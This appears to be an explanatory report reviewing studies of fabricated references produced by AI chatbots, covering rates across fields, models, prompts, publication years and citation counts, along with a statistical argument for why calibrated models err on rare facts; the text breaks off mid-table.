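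|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine, life sciences | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 nonexistent references in the four collections, assuming that the trend up to August continued through December. Social science and computer science had markedly higher rates than other fields. Within arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing tended to have more excess references, with a correlation of 0.44. This supports the view that chatbots caused much of the rise, though it does not prove that a chatbot invented any particular reference.

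The subtraction removes a constant catalogue gap without measuring it. If a collection always cited many French books that the catalogues lack, those books would raise the figures before and after 2022 equally and cancel out. The subtraction would not correct for authors citing more such works after 2022, or for a catalogue that stopped adding works from a particular source, as OpenAlex did with CNKI. Zhao and colleagues mention non-English journals as a source of false alarms but do not report results by language.

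The method could also miss some nonexistent references. It accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, even when there was no record of the work itself. This rule avoids counting real but obscure books as nonexistent, but it also accepts invented references that authors copy from one another. Since 2024, Google Scholar has contained a growing number of entries for works that appear only in reference lists.

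### The phantom citations that were real

In January 2026 İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in fifty surveys of research on language models were "phantoms" that led to no known work. After a reader asked how this fitted the paper's own breakdown of errors, İlter re-examined the data. He withdrew the figure in a corrected version in November 2026, which reports 13 fabricated references among 9,012, a rate of 0.14%, with an interval of 0.08% to 0.25%.

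Most of the phantoms came from the first step of the check. The original program read the surveys as PDF files, in which the space after a DOI was often missing. It took the DOI and the text that followed as one identifier, could not find it, and labelled it a hallucination. Of the 939 supposed phantoms, 652 were references to real works that the new check confirmed automatically. Another 208 matched nothing in the surveys' reference lists and were probably scraps of tables and captions. None of the 939 was one of the 13 fabricated references. Nine of those 13 were in the 16 surveys from which the program had extracted no citations.

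For the new audit, İlter took the references from the papers' source files. The program separated references it searched for and did not find from those it could not check, for example because a catalogue failed to respond. That separation would help with any language whose accents or alphabet cause queries to fail. The program still flagged 49 references as possibly fabricated, of which only five were. It had classed the other eight fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. İlter had to review 326 doubtful entries, with help from the chatbot Claude, and found 19 real works that the catalogues lacked. No second person checked the verdicts.

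When only 0.14% of references are fabricated, even a good check produces mostly false alarms. A check that wrongly rejects 1% of real works will flag about seven real works for every fabricated one. In a language where the catalogue misses 20% of real works, the check will flag about 140 real works for every fabricated one.

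## Which subjects draw the most nonexistent references?

Chatbots generally invent fewer references in language processing than in structural engineering, and fewer on depression than on less studied disorders. But the gaps depend heavily on the chatbot and the prompt, and some subjects have low rates of invented references in one study and high rates in another. Comparisons between subjects are only fair within a single study, because two studies usually also differ in their models, prompts and matching thresholds. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* suggests that rates in published papers also depend on how much researchers in each field write with AI, so those rates can't show which subjects lead chatbots to invent the most references.

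### Four research fields

Naser asked ten models about 101 topics in four fields, from gene editing to the corrosion of reinforced concrete.

| Field | References that failed the check |
|---|---|
| Language processing and AI | 26.6% |
| Biomedical research | 39.4% |
| Climate and environment | 41.8% |
| Structural engineering | 50.1% |

These figures use the strict threshold of 80, so they include many real works with wrong details. Naser gives no rates by field at the looser threshold, so part of the gap between AI and structural engineering could come from inaccurate references rather than nonexistent ones.

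Naser attributes the order of the fields to training data. AI researchers post much of their work as free preprints and discuss it on blogs, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals that leave fewer traces online. Consistent with this explanation, 77–92% of each model's confirmed references were to works anyone can read for free, compared with typically 50–55% of the published literature as a whole.

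The check may also have favoured some fields. Semantic Scholar, one of the three catalogues, is particularly useful for computer science and biomedicine, and the two fields with the lowest rates are in those subjects. A real engineering paper had fewer chances of a match. But most engineering journals register DOIs, so missing records probably explain only a small part of the gap of more than 23 percentage points.

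Naser reports that 55.0% of references failed when the request was for influential papers, and 74.1% failed when it was for significant advances from 2020 to 2025. The failure rate for all 69,557 references was 41.7%, which is lower than both, so the total must include references that neither figure covers.

The models probably did not write these references from memory. In some prompts, Naser supplied a list of papers and told the model to choose five, which a model can do correctly without having learned anything about the papers. If the models wrote about 45,000 references from memory, half for each kind of request, and copied the other 24,600 or so without error, the overall rate would be 41.7%. This is only a guess, because the published test statistic is about half what those numbers would give.

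If the guess is right, the rates for the four fields are also lower than they would be for answers from memory alone. The fields would still rank in the same order, as long as copied references were about equally common in each.

Chatbot references in computing are not always much more reliable than those in other subjects. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models 24 questions in each of six subject groups, then looked for the references in Crossref and Semantic Scholar. They confirmed 18.7% of the references in the social sciences, 13.2% in computing and 12.0% overall. The check classed many of the others as doubtful, so they cannot all be counted as nonexistent.

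The study's computing group included software engineering and security as well as AI, which may be why it did no better. The researchers treat the differences between subjects as descriptive and suggest that the catalogues may simply cover the social sciences better.

### Forty fields of computing

Xu and colleagues compared much narrower fields. They asked 13 models for references in forty branches of computing and checked 331,809 of them. The table shows the average failure rate in nine branches. The branch names follow arXiv's subject codes because the paper's list of results gives the wrong names for several codes.

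| Field | References that failed the check |
|---|---|
| Computation and language | 28.8% |
| Social and information networks | 29.3% |
| Data structures and algorithms | 29.8% |
| Computer vision | 33.6% |
| Machine learning | 41.9% |
| Artificial intelligence | 57.3% |
| Software engineering | 60.3% |
| Networking and internet architecture | 73.4% |
| Digital libraries | 80.2% |

Language processing has the lowest rate here, as it did in Naser's test, where it shared a category with AI. But AI has the fifteenth-highest rate of the forty, at 57.3%. Thin coverage is a poor explanation for that rate, since few research subjects probably have more text about them online.

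The prompt may be a better explanation. It required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references related to an example paper from the field and did not allow an empty answer. In AI, every reference from Grok 4 Fast failed the check, and Xu and colleagues found that the model had pieced most of them together from the example papers. Even without Grok, the AI average would fall only to about 54%, if each model counts equally.

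The choice of example may also explain why networking did so badly. The real work that the models cited most often in that field was an article on "green traffic engineering" for satellite networks. In emerging technologies, it was a description of a private 5G test network. Neither is an obvious classic, so the models were probably repeating the example papers.

In language processing and graphics, by contrast, the most frequent works were the famous ones that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, which lets a model consult documents before it answers, and NeRF, a method for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes. It is much easier to list thirty real works related to either of these than to traffic on satellite networks. The rates may therefore depend as much on how specialised each example was as on how well the training data covered the field.

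The hardest fields also differed by model. DeepSeek V3.1 failed on only 2.6% of references in computer vision but on 52.5% in arXiv's "other computer science" category. In hardware architecture, DeepSeek failed on 8.6% and Grok on 99.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 failed on 21.8% overall but on 97.2% in digital libraries. That field's small size might explain some of the difference, but such a large gap suggests that something also went wrong with the prompt.

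### Why did GPT-5 do so much worse than GPT-5-mini?

Naser's test and the test by Xu and colleagues included several of the same models, or close relatives. The failure rates are very different.

| Model | Naser | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 45.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Naser) or Kimi K2 (Xu) | 47.2% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5-mini (Naser) or GPT-5 (Xu) | 11.4% | 50.9% |

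GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, so it would be expected to retain fewer references than GPT-5. GPT-5-nano, which is smaller still, scored 23.3% in Naser's test. Xu and colleagues switched on web search for half of their requests, but GPT-5 failed on 42.5% of references even without it.

The instructions explain some of this. Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed. GPT-5-mini returned 3,555 references, while the eight models outside the GPT-5 family returned between 6,802 and 8,952 each. GPT-5-mini may have kept its failure rate down by leaving out doubtful works. GPT-5 could not do this in the other test because the prompt required an exact number of references.

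The lists of papers that Naser supplied could matter even more. Judging by the design, each model received about 606 prompts with these lists, and choosing five papers each time would produce 3,030 references. Those could make up most of GPT-5-mini's total, in which case 11.4% would be a poor measure of its accuracy from memory.

No single correction reconciles the two studies, because DeepSeek did better in the test with the stricter prompt. Xu and colleagues also checked references differently, without considering authors, and covered only computing fields, where DeepSeek may be particularly strong.

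The effect of changing only the prompt depends on the model. When Zhao, Tang and Qian asked for a survey with eight references instead of a paragraph with five, the share of references they could confirm rose from 38.1% to 47.5% for Claude Sonnet but fell from 9.0% to 2.0% for Qwen 2.5-14B, a much smaller model. This is probably because the stronger model could produce enough real references to fill a longer list, while the weaker one produced more fabricated ones.

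In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four chatbots, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, write 36 academic documents. The chatbots gave more invalid or inconsistent references when the demands for references were stricter. Without such demands, they more often made unsupported claims. Davis and Mahmoud conclude that these errors depend on how the task is set up, not simply on how difficult the topic is.

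### Familiar and unfamiliar illnesses

The best evidence that familiarity matters comes from a small study within one discipline. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) examines six literature reviews that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote in June 2025. The researchers chose three mental disorders that differ in public awareness and in how much they have been researched. The least familiar was body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance. For each disorder, they requested a general review and a specialised one on digital treatments, such as apps.

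| Disorder | Nonexistent, general review | Nonexistent, digital treatments | Both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 29% |

This comparison avoids several of the problems with larger ones because the model, wording and discipline stayed the same, and nearly all the references were to journal articles. The researchers searched for each work in several catalogues, then checked the journal's volume and issue before deciding that it did not exist. They counted a real work with a wrong DOI as real. The difference between depression and the other two disorders is therefore hard to attribute to how the references were checked or to the type of publication.

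Most of the results, but not all, fit the idea that thinly covered subjects draw more nonexistent references. In the specialised review of body dysmorphic disorder, 24% of the references were nonexistent, compared with 32% in the general review of the same disorder and 46% in the specialised review of binge eating. If coverage alone determined the rate, the specialised review of body dysmorphic disorder would have had the highest of the six. More than a hundred clinical trials have tested digital treatments for depression, about a dozen have done so for binge eating, and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder.

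The samples are too small to give that exception much weight. Even if each reference were an independent test, the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 47% for the specialised review of body dysmorphic disorder, and from 19% to 50% for the general one. The references were not independent, because each review came from a single conversation. Running every prompt twenty times would show whether the order is stable.

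A small literature may also contain fewer works than the user requests. Linardon and colleagues asked for at least twenty references in every review. GPT-4o gave only seventeen in the specialised review of body dysmorphic disorder, which may have reduced the number of references it invented.

### Do all models struggle with the same topics?

If thin coverage were the main cause, different models should have trouble with roughly the same topics, because they learn from much of the same public text. Seifi and Seyfi (2026) provide a partial test in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*. In March 2026, they asked three models, with search off, for ten references from 2020 or later on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the treatment of life-threatening brain conditions. The table gives the share of nonexistent references for six of the topics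 and for all ten together.

| Topic | GPT-5.3 | DeepSeek-V3 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High pressure in the skull that resists treatment | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| Complications of bleeding around the brain | 30% | 20% | 90% |
| Monitoring the brain with several instruments | 60% | 0% | 90% |
| Seizures that continue despite anaesthesia | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Severe stroke with swelling | 0% | 0% | 30% |
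| Blood pressure after bleeding in the brain | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| All ten topics | 27% | 8% | 50% |

The models seem to do badly on different topics. GPT-5.3 did worse on pressure in the skull than on any other topic, while Grok-4 gave ten references on it without an error. Across all ten topics, the correlation between these two models' rates is only 0.17.

But almost all of the disagreement comes from that one topic. Without it, the correlation across the other nine is 0.77. Both models did badly on monitoring and seizures and fairly well on blood pressure, as one would expect if some topics are harder for all models. It is not clear why Grok gave a perfect list on one topic when it invented half of its references overall. The 0.77 figure is uncertain because each topic had only ten references from a single conversation, and especially because it leaves out the topic where the models disagreed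 most.

The choice of model made at least as much difference as the topic. DeepSeek's worst rate on any topic was 20%, below GPT-5.3's average. A user with an obscure question may therefore gain more by switching chatbots than by choosing a better-known topic. However, the best chatbot in one study may not be the best in another.

Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista (2026) found in *Assessing the Performance of 8 AI Chatbots in Bibliographic Reference Retrieval* that Grok and DeepSeek did better than ChatGPT. But Grok-4 did worse than GPT-5.3 in the neurocritical care test, and Grok 4 Fast did much worse than GPT-5 in the test by Xu and colleagues. DeepSeek did well in all three tests.

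The study by Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista is also broader than most, with 400 references across five areas of knowledge. An even split would give 80 references for each area and only ten for each chatbot within it. If about 40% of references failed, two areas would have to differ by roughly 15 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A ranking of areas based on smaller differences would be unreliable, especially for any one chatbot.

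### Does a narrower question make things worse?

The reviews don't clearly show that a chatbot invents more references when the question is narrower. Across all three disorders, 17% of references in the general reviews and 24% in the specialised ones were nonexistent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For binge eating alone, the share rose from 17% in the general review to 46% in the specialised one.

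Older tests are no more consistent. *ChatGPT as Research Scientist* (2024), a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, found that invented references became more common as topics narrowed, but less common on the narrowest topics. The chatbots sometimes labelled their references as fictional. If they did this more often on very narrow topics, it could explain the fall, because references labelled as fictional don't deceive anyone.

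Linardon and colleagues also describe an early test of Google's chatbot Bard. None of its ten references on a broad question about schizophrenia was accurate. On a specific question about detecting suicidal behaviour with language-processing software, all five references had the wrong authors but led to real papers with matching titles. Fifteen references are too few to prove much, but they do not support the usual assumption that specific questions draw more nonexistent references than broad ones.

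A narrow question can lead to fewer nonexistent references if it contains the technical terms that appear in the titles of a few well-documented papers. It probably leads to more if the chatbot has already cited those papers and must keep adding to the list. The number of references requested may therefore matter more for a narrow topic than for a broad one, but none of these studies varied the two together.

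### Recent works

Chatbots are much less reliable when users ask for recent publications. In Naser's test, all ten models failed more often when asked for works from 2020 to 2025 than for influential works of any date. The gap ranged from 12 percentage points for GPT-5-mini to 24 for Llama 4 Scout, though these numbers are uncertain for the reasons given above.

Zhao, Tang and Qian tested the effect more directly by adding a range of publication years to otherwise similar requests. Every range ended in 2025, and the median range was five years long. The table shows the share of references they could confirm.

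| Model | No date limit | Recent works only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 6.8% | 1.1% |

At most 2.6% of the models' references fell outside the requested date range, but the models gave acceptable years to works that nobody could find. A user who checked only the dates would think the request had succeeded.

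Some of the missing works do exist. The researchers checked 35 doubtful references by hand and judged 16 to be nonexistent and 4 to be real, but could not decide about the other 15. New works also take time to reach catalogues, but this delay is unlikely to explain the difference between 23.5% and 1.9%.

Thin coverage is a plausible explanation. The training data contain no mentions of works published after they were collected, and few of works published shortly before, because others had little time to cite or discuss them. The date limit also leaves fewer acceptable works, so some of the effect would remain even if the model had learned recent and older papers equally well.

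Xu and colleagues sorted references by the year printed in them. The failure rate rose from 27.6% for references dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025. The models they tested all came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so they can have learned very few papers from 2025. But this breakdown is harder to interpret, because a model that invents a reference also invents its year. If a model tends to put recent years on invented references, recent references will have a high failure rate even if the model has learned the real recent literature quite well.

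AI did best in Naser's test, and the age of the works cannot explain why. Many of the AI topics, such as chain-of-thought reasoning and tool use in language models, have a literature only a few years old, which should have made AI one of the harder fields. Its low failure rate suggests that a large amount of freely available text can compensate for a short history, at least when people have written about the same papers repeatedly.

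### Sciences and humanities in 2023

Two early studies of ChatGPT covered a wide range of subjects, but neither can be used to rank them. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short papers on topics including Stonehenge, purgatory and molten salt nuclear reactors. Of the references, 55% of GPT-3.5's and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. The 84 papers contained 636 references, or about eight each, so the figures for a single topic would depend largely on chance.

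In *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References*, Mugaanyi, Cai and colleagues (2024) directly compared the sciences and humanities. In July and August 2023, they asked GPT-3.5 to write introductions to papers on ten topics. Their "natural sciences" were clinical and biomedical subjects, and their "humanities" were philosophy and psychology.

| Result | Natural sciences | Humanities |
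|---|---|---|
| References checked | 55 | 47 |
| Nonexistent works | 27.3% | 23.4% |
| Missing or wrong DOIs | 61.8% | 89.4% |

The share of nonexistent works was about 4 percentage points lower in the humanities, a difference well within the range of chance. With so few references, the true share could be as much as 21 points lower or 13 points higher. The researchers also left out highly specialised topics, where an effect of thin coverage is most likely to appear.

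ChatGPT's DOIs were clearly worse in the humanities, even though the works it cited there were at least as likely to be real. Mugaanyi and colleagues point out that humanities publishers adopted DOIs more slowly and that scholars in these fields cite more books, many of which have none. A chatbot that must supply a DOI for such a work has no correct one to give. Anyone who treated a bad DOI as proof of a nonexistent work would have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT invented far more references in the humanities.

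These results are for GPT-3.5. Zhao, Tang and Qian tested newer models on six subjects, and their results also give no sign that chatbots are weakest outside the natural sciences, since social science had the highest share of confirmed references.

### Where does the 80% for lower-income countries come from?

The paper by Mugaanyi and colleagues covers 102 references from one model and does not compare countries. Naser, however, describes it as checking 3,451 references from four models and finding failure rates above 80% when prompts mentioned lower-income countries.

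The figure comes from Kim, Kipchumba and Min (2025), in *Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication*. They asked four models of different sizes, from the lightweight GPT-4o-mini to the much larger DeepSeek V3, for articles on how people seek, use and share information in ten countries. Each prompt requested twenty journal articles with DOIs. The researchers then looked up every DOI in Crossref and calculated

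failure rate = DOIs that Crossref could not find ÷ references with a DOI.

The rate was about 48% for the United Kingdom and 50% for South Korea, but above 80% for India and Bangladesh. One model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, came close to 100% for Bangladesh. The phrase "lower-income countries" refers to India, Kenya and Bangladesh, which the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income. The study included no low-income countries.

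This is the rate of broken identifiers, not of nonexistent references. A real article counts as a failure if its DOI has one wrong digit, or if it never had a DOI and the model makes one up to satisfy the prompt. Made-up DOIs could be more common for some countries than for others, because many of their local journals cannot afford DOIs or do not use them. Kim and colleagues mention a Kenyan medical journal in which 45% of the references lacked DOIs.

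The test can also miss invented works. Linardon and colleagues looked up 33 DOIs that GPT-4o had attached to nonexistent references, and 21 led to real but unrelated articles. Kim and colleagues would have counted all 21 as valid, since they did not compare each DOI's record with the cited title or authors. They acknowledge that their method probably misses many fabrications.

Thin coverage may still explain part of the gap between countries. The gap appeared for all five kinds of question, from about 13 percentage points on information needs to 28–30 on information seeking and general behaviour. It narrowed for works dated in the 2020s because the rates for richer countries rose towards those for poorer ones, which would make sense if the newest research is thinly covered everywhere. Someone would have to search for the titles to separate the effect of thin coverage from that of the supply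 of DOIs.

The differences between countries do not follow language in any simple way. Researchers in India and Kenya publish a lot in English, yet the models did badly on both countries, while South Korea had almost the same rate as the United Kingdom. But the prompts were all in English, so the models may have listed mostly English articles about South Korea. Asking for articles in Korean could have produced very different results.

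## Why are well-known works cited correctly and obscure ones not?

A famous paper's title and authors appear in thousands of reference lists, lecture notes and blog posts, so a model's training data repeat them many times, while the details of an obscure article may appear only a few times. Las Vergnas suspected that this was why ChatGPT did so badly on French works, but he could not measure it. Later experiments support a link between repetition and accuracy, although the main experiment on references used citation counts as a proxy for how often a work appears in the training data.

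### How repetition makes a reference reproducible

Each time the model predicts a token during training, its internal numbers are adjusted slightly to make the token that came next in the text more probable. Each further mention of a reference reinforces the earlier adjustments. A single mention has a small effect, and later training on other text can partly undo it.

To reproduce a whole reference, the model has to get a long run of tokens right. The table assumes a reference of forty tokens and the same chance of getting each token right.

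| Chance of the right token at each step | Chance of getting all forty right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 96% |

A partly learned reference will therefore nearly always contain a mistake, even if most of its tokens are correct. Some tokens, particularly those in page numbers, are much harder to get right than others.

Each extra mention of a work in the training data helps less than the one before. Niimi cites work by Carlini and colleagues, who found that a model's chance of reproducing a passage rises with the logarithm of the number of times the passage appears in the training data. Going from 10 mentions to 100 therefore helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Kandpal and colleagues, whom Niimi also cites, found that models answered questions more accurately when their training data contained more documents relevant to the answer. This directly links frequency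 to recall, but the study tested answers to questions rather than references.

### Citation counts and accuracy in GPT-4.1

Niimi tested the idea on references in 2025 by asking GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in June 2024, for five recent papers on each of twenty computing topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were correct, 68 were partly wrong and 17 were to nonexistent papers. Niimi looked up all of them in Google Scholar and recorded each paper's citation count.

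For the real papers, Niimi used software to score how similar each reference was to the true record, with 1 meaning identical. The scale is lenient. One reference scored 0.798 even though its co-authors, venue, volume and page numbers were wrong.

The correlation between this score and the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75, so citations accounted for about 56% of the variation in accuracy. That is a strong relationship, given that citation counts only indirectly measure how often the training data mention a paper. Accuracy was also more predictable for famous papers, with scores typically about 0.11 from the trend for the most-cited third and 0.20 for the least-cited third.

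A second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Niimi gave each reference 2 points if it was entirely correct, 1 if it was partly wrong and 0 if the work did not exist, then split the references at the median of 818 citations. The upper group averaged 1.245 and the lower group 0.725. The statistics in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, an earlier version of the same study, show that this comparison included the nonexistent works. These 17 works have no citations, so they presumably all went into the lower group and pulled its average down.

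The two averages imply 49 references in the upper group and 51 in the lower. If the lower group contained all 17 nonexistent works, its average without them would be about 1.09, and the gap would shrink from 0.52 to 0.16. On the same assumption, 12 of the 49 references in the upper group were entirely correct (24%), compared with 3 of the 34 real papers in the lower group (9%). About three-quarters of the references to better-known papers therefore still contained a mistake.

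### Is there a threshold?

Niimi identifies two thresholds. At about 90 citations, GPT-4.1 starts to move from piecing references together to recalling them. Beyond about 1,200, it reproduces them almost word for word. The straight line fitted to the same data does not support the second threshold. Its equation is

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Citations | Predicted similarity |
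|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 |
| 1,248 (claimed saturation) | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 |

At the claimed saturation point, the line predicts a score below 0.798, which is what the reference with the wrong co-authors and venue scored. The line reaches 1 only at about 20,000 citations. A straight line fits poorly near the top of the scale, and for a paper with 75,567 citations it predicts an impossible 1.12. Niimi also fitted an S-shaped curve, which levels off as it should, but at 1,248 citations that curve has covered only about 80% of the distance between the lowest and highest scores.

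The lower threshold is the midpoint of this S-shaped curve, which rises gently from 24% of the range at 10 citations to 78% at 1,000. Every S-shaped curve has a midpoint, so finding one does not show that anything changes abruptly there.

The upper threshold, 1,248 citations, is the lowest count at which Niimi found a nearly perfect reference. GPT-4.1 can therefore recall a paper with that many citations almost perfectly, but it may not usually do so. The four mistaken references that Niimi prints as examples are all to papers with more than 1,248 citations.

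| Real paper | Citations | Similarity | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Generative adversarial networks" | 19,612 | 0.914 | Title, year, volume, pages |
| "Retrieval-augmented generation" | 12,218 | 0.816 | Last author, year, venue |
| "Switch transformers" | 3,143 | 0.864 | Most authors, year, venue |
| "Self-supervised learning" | 2,613 | 0.829 | All authors, year, journal |

The first of these errors may have happened because the paper resembles other well-known works. Ian Goodfellow was lead author of both "Generative adversarial nets" (2014) and "Generative adversarial networks" (2020), and other researchers have published surveys with similar titles. GPT-4.1 listed Goodfellow and his real co-authors but called the paper "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Niimi describes this as memory interference, in which a model blends records that resemble each other.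 More mentions of the paper would not necessarily prevent this, since the similar works are well known too.

### Titles before page numbers

Niimi also checked seven details in each of the 68 partly wrong references. The table shows how strongly the accuracy of each detail rose with the logarithm of the citation count.

| Detail | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Title | 0.60 |
| Co-authors | 0.57 |
| First author | 0.50 |
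| Journal or conference | 0.37 |
| Pages | 0.31 |
| Volume | 0.25 |
| Year | 0.04 |

The model's accuracy on titles and first authors started to improve at fairly low citation counts. It hardly ever got co-authors and journals right for works with fewer than about 1,000 citations, but its accuracy rose quickly above that. This rapid rise is why accuracy on co-authors correlates strongly with citation count, even though it only starts to improve at higher counts.

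Niimi thinks the order reflects where people mention each detail. A blog post or lecture may give a paper's title and first author, but the full author list, journal and page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists. This could explain why chatbots so often attach the wrong journal or pages to a real paper.

The result for years is odd, because years appear in most citations. Niimi suggests that the model guesses when researchers were most active on the topic instead of recalling the year of a particular paper. A simpler explanation is the prompt, which asked for recent papers and included a template with 2023 as the sample year. All four of the mistaken references above gave 2023 instead of the true year. The analysis also left out the 15 references that were entirely correct, including the year. When Chen and colleagues tested smaller models, the strongest one got years right about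 as often as titles.

### What citation counts leave out

Niimi tested a single model on 100 English-language computing papers, so the thresholds may not apply to other models, fields or languages. A book with 90 citations could be a classic in a small humanities field, while a paper on language models with that many would be unremarkable. The references also came in lists of five, so they provide less information than 100 separate requests would.

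A citation count is only a rough guide to how often a work appears in training data. Niimi collected the counts in October 2025, sixteen months after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and papers in fast-moving fields may have gained many of their citations in between. A widely read work, such as a popular tutorial, may also appear all over the web but have few citations.

Niimi points to a later test with 1,000 references in which two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, still invented references. It is unclear whether these models need fewer mentions of a work than GPT-4.1 to learn it.

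### Why rare facts lead to errors

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) also gives a statistical argument that some models must make errors about rare facts, however good the training data. It considers facts that can't be worked out from other facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch. The result applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match real frequencies. If a calibrated model gives a group of statements a combined probability of 10%, those statements make up about 10% of the text it learned to imitate. The first stage of training tends to produce roughly calibrated models.

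The argument starts from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much is missing from a sample. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 150 of them are each the only one of their species on the list. The estimated chance that the next bird will belong to a new species is 150 ÷ 1,000, or 15%.

The same reasoning applies to references. If 15% of the mentions of works in the training data are of works mentioned only once, about 15% of the mentions in similar new text will be of works absent from the training data. A calibrated model must therefore assign about 15% of its probability to works it has not seen. But it cannot distinguish the real ones from the far more numerous plausible works that do not exist, so nearly all of that 15% goes to invented works.

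The minimum error rate is therefore

error rate ≥ *s* − *δ* − small corrections.

Here *s* is the number of works mentioned exactly once divided by the total number of mentions, and *δ* measures how far the model is from being calibrated.

Kalai and Vempala simplify the problem by assuming that the training texts are accurate, independent of one another and contain at most one such fact each. They also assume that false possibilities greatly outnumber true ones, and that the training texts give no reason to consider one unseen possibility much more likely than another. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". They also showed that a calibrated model can reduce its error rate to about *s*, so the minimum could not be much higher in general.

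The largest correction in the 2025 version is (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. It is about half a percentage point for a billion examples but 12 points for a million. The guarantee is therefore weaker for a small literature, even though errors may be more common there.

### An example with two literatures

The table compares two imaginary literatures, one well covered in the training data and one thinly covered. The figures are per 1,000 mentions, on the assumption that both literatures are large enough for the corrections not to matter.

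| | Well covered | Thinly covered |
|---|---|---|
| Works mentioned once | 150 | 600 |
| Other works | 85, with 10 mentions each | 100, with 4 mentions each |
| Single mentions as a share of all mentions (*s*) | 15% | 60% |
| Works mentioned once as a share of all works | 64% | 86% |
| Minimum error rate for a calibrated model | 15% | 60% |

The theory uses the share of mentions. Using the share of works instead would wrongly put the minimum rate above 50% for both literatures. If the model's calibration were off by 10 percentage points (*δ* = 0.10), the minimum rates would fall to 5% and 50%.

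*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the theory on very simple models. The models were trained on film records that each list an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, much like the parts of a reference. They chose each item based only on the one before, so they could easily attach the wrong director to a film. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to 50%. It did not reach 100% because the models also became less well calibrated, which lowers the minimum share of false statements that the theory predicts.

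Miao and Kearns then trained small language models on made-up biographies and saw the same tendency. These experiments are useful because the researchers controlled how often each fact appeared, whereas Niimi could only observe that highly cited papers did better.

### Does the theory explain invented references?

Kalai and Vempala doubt that their theory explains invented references. Researchers and publishers want people to find their work, so even an article that nobody has cited usually appears on the author's CV, a university website and several indexes. Apart from very new publications, few works would have only one mention. So *s* for references could be far below the 15% and 60% in the example, which would make the minimum error rate low too.

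They suggest that limited capacity is a more likely cause. A model has to store a great deal of information in a fixed set of numbers, and it may not retain the details of a work that its training data mention only three or four times. If every work in a literature had exactly three mentions, *s* would be zero and the theory would predict no errors, but a real model could still get most of the references wrong. The number of mentions would matter, but not in the way the formula describes.

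Naser's results fit this explanation. In both pairs of related models that differed in size, the larger model had a lower failure rate at either matching threshold. Llama 4 Maverick did better than Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5-mini did better than GPT-5-nano. Related models probably learned from similar data, so the extra capacity may well have helped. But newer models are not always better, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5.

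If a model retains only part of what it learns about an obscure work, many of its incorrect references should resemble real ones. Naser sorted the references that failed the strict check by how closely they matched the nearest catalogue record.

| Score out of 100 | Share of failed references |
|---|---|
| 65–79 | 58.3% |
| 50–64 | 31.0% |
| 30–49 | 4.7% |
| Below 30 | 6.0% |

Only 6% had no detectable resemblance to anything in the catalogues. Most of those in the top row probably refer to real works but give wrong details, and many in the second row look like distorted versions of real titles. Some resemblances must be coincidental, though, because the catalogues contain hundreds of millions of works and many academic titles share phrases.

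### Why doesn't the model just say it doesn't know?

A chatbot that has not learned a reference could decline to give one. Kalai and colleagues stress that errors are unavoidable only for calibrated models, and a model that declines whenever its confidence is low is not calibrated in this sense. Developers could encourage such refusals in the later stages of training, when they teach a model how to respond to users.

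Most of the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale but may still score "I don't know" below a fairly good answer that contains invented facts.

The reward for guessing matters most for obscure works because a model's uncertainty is greatest for those. Suppose a chatbot has a 95% chance of citing a classic paper correctly and a 20% chance for an obscure one. The table shows its average score under ordinary marking and under a system that deducts three points for each wrong answer.

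| Response | Ordinary marking | Three points off for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to the classic | 0.95 | 0.80 |
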